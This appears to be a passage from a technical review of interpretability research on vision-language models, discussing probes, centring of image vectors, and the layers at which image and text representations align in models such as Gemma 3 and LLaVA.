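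To test this, researchers could train a text probe at every layer and apply each one to the image vectors at every layer, centring the vectors each time. In a 32-layer model, some of the 32 × 32 combinations will score well by luck, so researchers should choose the best combination on one set of images and test it on another.

The remaining possibility is that the model represents the concept along a different direction for images than for text. If so, a probe refitted on image vectors will succeed where every centred text probe fails, and the image direction will have a low cosine with the text direction. Both directions should be computed with the same method, since averages and probes can give different directions for one concept. In three VLMs, Savietto and colleagues found that directions from averages steered more reliably than directions from probes.

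| Text probe, same layer | After centring | Probe from another text layer, centred | Refitted on images | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fails | works | – | works | constant offset |
| fails | fails | works | works | different stage of processing |
| fails | fails | fails | works | different direction |
| fails | fails | fails | fails | concept absent, not linear, or at other positions |

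A refitted probe can also succeed for the wrong reason, for example by detecting the grass that often surrounds animals. Testing it on kinds of animal and background missing from its training data would reduce this risk. If a dog covers only 5% of a picture, averaging over all the image positions dilutes its contribution, so it may be better to probe the patches that show the dog or the words that follow the image.

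### Early, middle or late

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for early alignment in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*. They took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Starting from a grey image, they adjusted the pixels until the image's vectors at that layer, minus those for a plain grey image, pointed in the same direction as the word's vector. They then asked GPT-5 what the picture showed.

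At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and activities, 70% of the seasons and 30% of the celebrations when given a hint about the category. The hint makes seasons easier to guess because there are only four. Without it, only animals were reliably recognisable. But an arbitrary direction would be unlikely to produce a recognisable animal, so some word directions must correspond to visual features as early as layer 1.

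The method shows that a suitable picture exists, but an ordinary photograph of a cat might move only slightly along the "cat" direction, even though the optimised image moves far along it. Wybitul and colleagues also point out that failing to produce a recognisable image is not evidence against alignment, since the optimisation may have failed.

| Model | Language weights trained with images | What the study compared | Where alignment appeared |
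|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B with CLIP | no | image vectors with a text dictionary, not centred | around layer 18 of 26 |
| Gemma 3 4B | yes | optimised images with words, both centred | from layer 1 of 34 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | yes | neighbours of image and caption prompts, at the last position | layers 6–13 of 32 |
| OneVision-1.5-4B | yes | the same | layers 16–22 of 36 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | yes | features with matching meanings in images and text | increasingly from layer 8 to 24 |

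These results are more compatible than they look. A text dictionary applied to uncentred vectors will show a mismatch while the modality gap persists, but a centred comparison can find shared directions despite the gap. If image vectors start out resembling word vectors from later layers, comparing the two at the same layer makes alignment seem to start later than it does. Alignment also can't appear at the last position of a prompt until attention has carried image information there, so a study that measures only that position will miss any alignment that appears elsewhere before then.

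The models were also trained differently. Gemma 2 was frozen, so it could not adapt to images, and its connector was a single linear layer. Gemma 3 learned to process image and text tokens together, so its early layers could adapt. Palacios and colleagues found that tuning LLaVA greatly increased the agreement between images and captions, which suggests that freezing caused some of the delay in Gemma 2.

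Applying both methods to the same models would separate these explanations. If centring the image vectors in the frozen Gemma 2 made the text dictionary fit them from the first layers, the late alignment would mostly reflect an offset. If centring made little difference, and the optimised images were recognisable from layer 1 in Gemma 3 but not in the frozen model, training the language weights would be the more likely cause.
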